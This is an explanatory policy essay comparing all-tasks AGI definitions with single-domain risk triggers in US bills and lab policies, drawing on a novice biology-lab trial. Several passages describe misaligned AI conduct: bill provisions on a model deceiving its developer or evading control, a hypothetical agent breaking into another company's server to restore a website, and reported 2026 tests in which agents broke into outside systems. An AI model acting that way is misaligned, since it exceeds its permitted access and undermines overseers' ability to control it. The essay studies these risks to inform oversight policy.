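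The July version of the FRONTIER Act defines danger without requiring a model to have general abilities. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* gives its purpose as federal oversight of both development and deployment. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable, material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must do so by helping someone develop or release a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

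California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk much as the FRONTIER Act does, except on hacking. SB 53 covers help only with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The FRONTIER Act also covers help with cyber weapons. This suits uneven AI better, because the imaginary system might write the software that makes a long hacking campaign possible even if it could never run one by itself.

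Both definitions depend on a single large incident. A thousand attacks that each did $5 million of damage would total $5 billion, but none would come close to the threshold. The July bill partly makes up for this by setting a lower threshold for what companies must report. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post about the bill, counts four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which don't require any harm. One is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls. The post criticizes the bill because officials could see a lot but still act only on large events. Hashim and colleagues note that the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards.

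Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Under this kind of licensing system, a model stays off the market during a dispute about what it can do, rather than staying available until the government proves that it crossed a threshold. Harmless models also have to wait, and officials still need a rule for which models are advanced enough to require a license.

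Officials would also need a standard for "dangerous". *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, each with its own safeguards. The levels are modeled on the categories for nuclear facilities and biology laboratories. Such a scale could trigger safeguards for an AI that is highly capable in only one domain, but it would sometimes restrict useful work, since software defenders and vaccine researchers need many of the same abilities as attackers.

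The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in regulating development. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow or what inputs go into developing frontier models, and require a specified level of human oversight. They think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. A limit on growth could apply to AI at any level of ability, but someone would have to choose which abilities to measure. Average ability across many tasks could stay within the limit while hacking ability grew faster than allowed.

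The bill's sponsors also want emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). That authority would take effect almost immediately, and most of the other measures after 18 months. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR recently measured, they would double five times before most of the law applied. A 27-hour horizon would grow to about 860 hours, or roughly five months of full-time work.

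## Whether waiting for every task delays action

An all-tasks definition delays action when AI already has the abilities a harm requires but still fails at an unrelated task on the list. The table compares the main cases and gives abilities as of late 2026 unless it states another date.

| Definition or threshold | Binding task | Risk-relevant abilities by then | Action taken | What prompted it |
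|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | an Atari game, for a system that also passes three other tests | turning some recent software flaws into attacks | none | nothing |
| Metaculus, general AI | probably assembling a model car | hacking, speeding up AI research | none | nothing |
| 2023 survey, every task | unknown, probably physical work | hacking, speeding up AI research | none | nothing |
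| AGI score of 100% | remembering things between conversations | beating most virologists on troubleshooting questions (2025) | none | nothing |
| OpenAI–Microsoft contract | none identified, as OpenAI never declared AGI | doubling some researchers' output, by their own estimate (early 2026) | fixed dates replaced AGI | a wish for predictable payments |
| OpenAI's "AGI era" claim | office and physical work, by the charter's definition | breaking into well-defended systems | limits on help with hacking | a cyberattack threshold |
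| Anthropic, replacing a junior researcher | vague, week-long tasks (February 2026) | doubling staff's output, by their own estimate | a new threshold | a rewrite of the whole policy |
| Anthropic, doubling the pace of progress | none, because full replacement is only an alternative | speeding up AI research | new monitoring, security and testing duties | expected progress |
| Hawley–Blumenthal, superintelligence | long work in open-ended settings | hacking, speeding up AI research | none, as the bill isn't law | nothing |

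No AGI definition that required AI to do every task triggered a precaution. OpenAI's limits on hacking and Anthropic's new duties each came from thresholds in a single domain.

This is weaker evidence against strict definitions than it looks. Nobody had promised to act when a Metaculus question resolved or a model scored 100% on the AGI scale, so those definitions didn't delay any action. Some definitions also stayed unmet for reasons unrelated to uneven ability. The Microsoft contract depended on a declaration that OpenAI never made, and a developer may never arrange the Metaculus tests.

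Anthropic's junior-researcher threshold is the only safety trigger in the table that an AI weakness delayed while a company was using it. It lasted about eleven months. Even that delay may not have mattered much, since METR thinks causes other than AI probably explained most of Anthropic's faster progress in late 2025.

The cases also differ in how closely the task that keeps an AI from meeting the definition is related to danger. Vague, week-long tasks are a large part of research, so an AI that fails at them is probably less able to do research by itself. But assembling a model car is unrelated to hacking, so an AI that fails at it could still be able to hack.

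### The case for a strict definition

Morris and colleagues give the best reasons for not acting on one impressive ability. They argue that a very uneven AI depends on people, which makes it less likely to escape control and probably brings more human oversight. An AI that is about equally good at everything could carry out a whole plan alone. If they are right, an all-tasks definition roughly marks the point at which AI can manage without people.

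The argument that waiting for every task would cause little delay is strongest for the most extreme harm, in which AI takes control permanently. To do without people, AI would have to run power stations, make chips and repair its own machines. It would need to do many tasks, including a lot of physical work, so it might become able to cause this harm only shortly before it meets a definition that requires every task.

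They argue that catastrophic plans combine several skills, and that as an AI's weakest abilities improve, new areas of exceptional ability become more likely. Both points are also reasons to look beyond a single high score.

Early triggers can also be false alarms. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was beating 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). A government that relied on such scores might have declared an emergency, and many experts would have supported it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters what percentage of novices would succeed at three laboratory tasks with AI's help. The median forecast was 27%, and the median among virologists was 40%, but the actual figure was 5.2%.

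False alarms cost money, can make scientists' work harder if safeguards refuse legitimate questions, and may make people less willing to believe the next warning. But the forecasters didn't overreact to their mistake. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The public might be less forgiving of a government that had mistakenly declared an emergency.

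Loose claims about AGI, like those that followed the launch of GPT-6 Astra, can damage credibility in the same way. With a strict written definition, other people can at least check a claim against it.

### A trial with novices in a real laboratory

The 5.2% comes from a randomized trial, which also shows that failing at one step can be enough to prevent a harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the kind of lab work needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a virus that isn't known to cause disease.

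The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a real laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions. Apart from safety training and a short course on using AI, nobody taught them anything, and they had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who judged their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

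The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain a difference that small (P = 0.759).

AI did seem to help with some of the work. In the group with AI, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the group without it, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a hand technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

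Assembling DNA was much harder than growing cells. Only 12 of the 77 people with AI assembled the DNA, according to *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND. So even if AI had made everyone perfect at growing cells and producing the virus, at most 12 of them could have completed all three tasks.

The trial doesn't rule out that AI made a difference. So few people finished that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have missed the effect almost two times in three. Hong and colleagues pooled the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74 to 2.62.

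Hong and colleagues made the work easier than a real attack would be by providing the laboratory and materials, simplifying some tasks, and not asking anyone to combine the steps into one project. But the trial was also harder in some ways, since a real attacker could get help from an expert or keep trying for longer than eight weeks.

Most of the models are also more than 17 months old. Participants started with Anthropic's Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, among others, and didn't get GPT-5 until August 2025. Trials often have this problem because they take so long. In medicine, the median randomized trial of a language model tested one released 21 months earlier, according to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026). Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

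### How people and tools fill the gaps

Rodriguez and colleagues read the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI, and found that bad advice partly explained the trial's result. Many people took that result to mean that hand skill protects the world from amateur bioweapons. Before assembling any DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces and the right way to join them, which they could do entirely at a computer. Of the 60 people with AI who got as far as requesting materials, 31 used the wrong pieces or the wrong method in their last attempt, often after the models had given them incorrect advice.

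Of the 29 who chose correctly, 12 (41%) succeeded in the laboratory. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have assembled the DNA, twice as many as did. This estimate may be too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. But models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back, so the weakest step in the trial may already have improved.

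Tools can also replace some manual skill. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a language model wrote the instructions for a laboratory robot that joined pieces of DNA. All three experiments worked after the model corrected errors that people had pointed out. Joining DNA is only one routine step and is far from making a weapon, but many novices failed at it.

Sometimes the user's skill limits what they get out of an AI model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it on biology tasks done at a computer. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so a more skilled user could presumably have done better with them.

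Results also vary greatly between users. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans but did no laboratory work. In the group that used a rival model, one person earned about 85% of the group's points. A group average is a poor measure of what such a person can do, and one such person might be enough for an attack.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. They rely on examples of what the models can explain, and the trial shows that users can have an explanation and still be far from completing the laboratory work. But the trial tested novices, so it doesn't rule out that people with more training were already getting dangerous help.

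AI still has weaknesses that matter in a laboratory. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but it helps less with experiments. One reason may be poor judgment about what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decision points in drug discovery and genomics, and scored their choice of next step against what the laboratory had decided. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the scoring criteria.

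The score is rough because each agent tried each task only once and a good scientist might sometimes disagree with what the laboratory did. The hints were more revealing than the score, because a single sentence was enough to show that the agents already had the relevant knowledge. An experienced biologist might therefore make up for this weakness easily. The weakness also matters less to someone who only wants to follow a known procedure.

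Toner calls combinations of people and AI "centaurs" and expects that they may remain important for a long time because people can make up for what AI does badly. This weakens the argument that uneven AI is safer. If an AI needs human help to do something terrible, that need protects people only if everyone who could help would refuse. Such refusal is more likely when the AI is acting against its users than when one of them is the attacker.

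The other arguments for strictness support something less than an all-tasks definition. A harm that needs several abilities still doesn't need every ability on the list. Improvement in an AI's weakest abilities is a good reason to measure them and to take more care as they improve. But an all-tasks definition gives no warning during that improvement, because it is met only when even the weakest abilities reach the required human level.

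### Great skill with poor judgment

Morris and colleagues describe a danger that comes from uneven abilities, which they call the "Golem Problem" after the clay figure of Jewish legend. An AI that is superhuman in a narrow domain but doesn't have enough common sense to operate safely might pursue a narrowly defined goal without foreseeing the consequences. For example, an agent told to get a website working again as fast as possible might break into another company's server to fetch a missing file, even though nobody meant any harm.

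In 2026, AI agents broke into outside systems during tests, before AI had met any agreed definition of AGI.

Morris and colleagues suggest that gaps in AI's abilities make it less likely to escape control, but they also present the Golem Problem. Both could be true, because a weakness in long-term planning may keep an AI from taking over, while a weakness in judging its situation makes smaller accidents more likely. They call for research on how unevenness relates to real risks, and until somebody does it, nobody knows which effect is larger.

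Whether waiting for every task delays action probably depends on which abilities are strong and which are weak. Morris and colleagues contrast a model that is very persuasive but often wrong about facts with one that is good at hacking but easy to jailbreak. The first could mislead many people without anyone intending it, while the second is more useful to criminals. The jaggedness index could give both the same score because it doesn't record which abilities are strong.

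An AGI definition that requires every task, including those that need common sense, would be met too late to warn of harms that arise when an AI is strong in one ability and weak in another.

### Is matching people the wrong yardstick?

Some researchers think AI developers shouldn't aim for human-level ability across all tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that human intelligence isn't general. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and they seem general to themselves mostly because they don't notice what they can't do. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, since ordinary computers play far better.

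Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, also argue that with limited time and computing power, an AI that concentrates on a few tasks can become better at them than one that has to learn everything. Their best example is AlphaFold, which greatly improved predictions of protein shapes because its developers designed it for that problem, and they see no reason for it to learn unrelated tasks such as folding laundry.

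Goldfeder and colleagues support this claim with a theorem that no single learning method works best on every possible problem. The theorem has limited relevance, because most possible problems have no pattern and nobody needs to solve them. Problems that people care about often have a lot in common, and the researchers accept that learning several related tasks together can help. The same general models have since become excellent at both mathematics and programming, which is also evidence against a strong version of their claim.

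Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that this argument confuses general with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people never have enough of any of the three.

That dispute makes little difference to triggers. Even if human intelligence were perfectly general, a trigger based on human parity could miss dangerous abilities that only machines have. If developers follow Goldfeder and colleagues' advice and build many specialized systems, there may never be a single system that meets a definition requiring every task.

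Goldfeder and colleagues would instead measure how fast an AI learns new skills. This would be a useful addition to a trigger, because people have time to prepare if an AI needs a year to learn a missing skill, but almost none if it needs a day. However, they were proposing a goal for research, not a trigger, and their own definition requires AI to be able to learn to beat people at "any task humans can do". Read literally, this definition also requires every task, so it would not be met until AI could learn to outperform people even at the task it finds hardest to learn. Testers would still have to choose which new skills to measure.

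### Starting precautions and ending oversight

People could use an all-tasks definition to decide when to begin precautions or when AI no longer needs human workers or overseers. The consequences of a mistake differ greatly between these two decisions.

Suppose that a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L if AI has some dangerous ability. If p is the chance that AI has the ability, the precaution is worth its cost once

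p > C/L.

If C is $10 million and L is $10 billion, people should act when the chance passes one in a thousand.

Now suppose that ending human oversight saves C but causes the loss L if AI still has a weakness that the overseers were making up for. If q is the chance of such a weakness, ending oversight is worthwhile only when

q < C/L.

With the same figures, people should start precautions while AI is still very unlikely to have the dangerous ability, and end oversight only when it is very unlikely to have a remaining weakness. Waiting until AI can do every task would start precautions far too late, but it is a sensible minimum requirement for ending oversight.

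The forecasters' answers give a rough idea of what early precautions might be worth. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a new trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Given that result, the median forecaster would raise their estimate from 0.3% to 0.7% for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. An extra 0.4 percentage points of risk of losing $1 trillion is an expected loss of $4 billion, so removing a tenth of that extra risk would be worth $400 million. This estimate is very uncertain, but it is far more than the $1.9 million that the trial by Hong and colleagues cost, according to METR.

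Some precautionary steps should come earlier than others. METR, one of whose researchers helped run the trial, distinguishes between when a company should start developing safeguards and when they have to work reliably. Classifiers that block help with weapons can take teams of engineers months to build, so a company that waited for a trial to show a danger would have none ready. Starting early also lets the company measure how often the classifiers refuse harmless questions and improve them.

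Anthropic did something like this with its early classifiers for Claude Opus 4. Participants in the trial used models from the same series with the classifiers turned off, and apparently gained little. The precaution may have come earlier than necessary, but the trial was too small to show that, and Anthropic got months of practice with the system. A stricter standard makes sense for more burdensome safeguards. METR would accept a few months of somewhat higher risk between trials if misuse is unlikely and the company can still tighten its safeguards, which it can't do after publishing a model's weights.

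Waiting is also riskier if AI stays uneven. Toner notes that if AI improved evenly, it might make sense to wait for better models before trying hard to automate safety research or defenses against cyberattacks and disease. But if progress is uneven, AI could become good at causing these problems long before it is good at solving them, so people need to work on the defensive uses now.

Requiring every task makes more sense for deciding when to end oversight, as long as the list of tasks fits the job. A hospital that wants AI to read scans without a radiologist needs the AI to do every part of the radiologist's job, including dealing with rare diseases and bad images, but doesn't need to know whether it can prove theorems. If the list covered all human tasks, radiologists would have to keep checking scans until robots could also do unrelated physical work, such as folding laundry.

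A strict list for each job would also protect against overconfidence. Morris and colleagues warn that people who see an AI do something brilliant tend to overestimate its other abilities and trust it too much. Many of the consultants in the 2023 experiment made this mistake with GPT-4. An employer who had to check every task would be less likely to stop supervising an AI just because it was excellent at most of them.

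Jobs may disappear before AI can do every task on even a strict list, because employers can rearrange work so that fewer people handle the parts AI does badly. Morris and colleagues expect AI with very uneven abilities to work mostly alongside people. They think AI with more even abilities might have little effect on jobs until it becomes better value than human workers, and might then replace them very quickly. If a government waited for AI to meet an all-tasks definition before preparing to support workers, layoffs could already have started. Support for workers is a precaution, so it should start earlier.

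People supervise AI partly to make up for its weaknesses and partly to check that it is doing what they want, and no list of tasks covers the second purpose. An AI that could do every task would no longer need people to make up for its weaknesses, but by Morris and colleagues' own argument, it would be harder to control because it wouldn't depend on anyone. A company would need separate evidence about the AI's goals before it stopped checking what the AI did.
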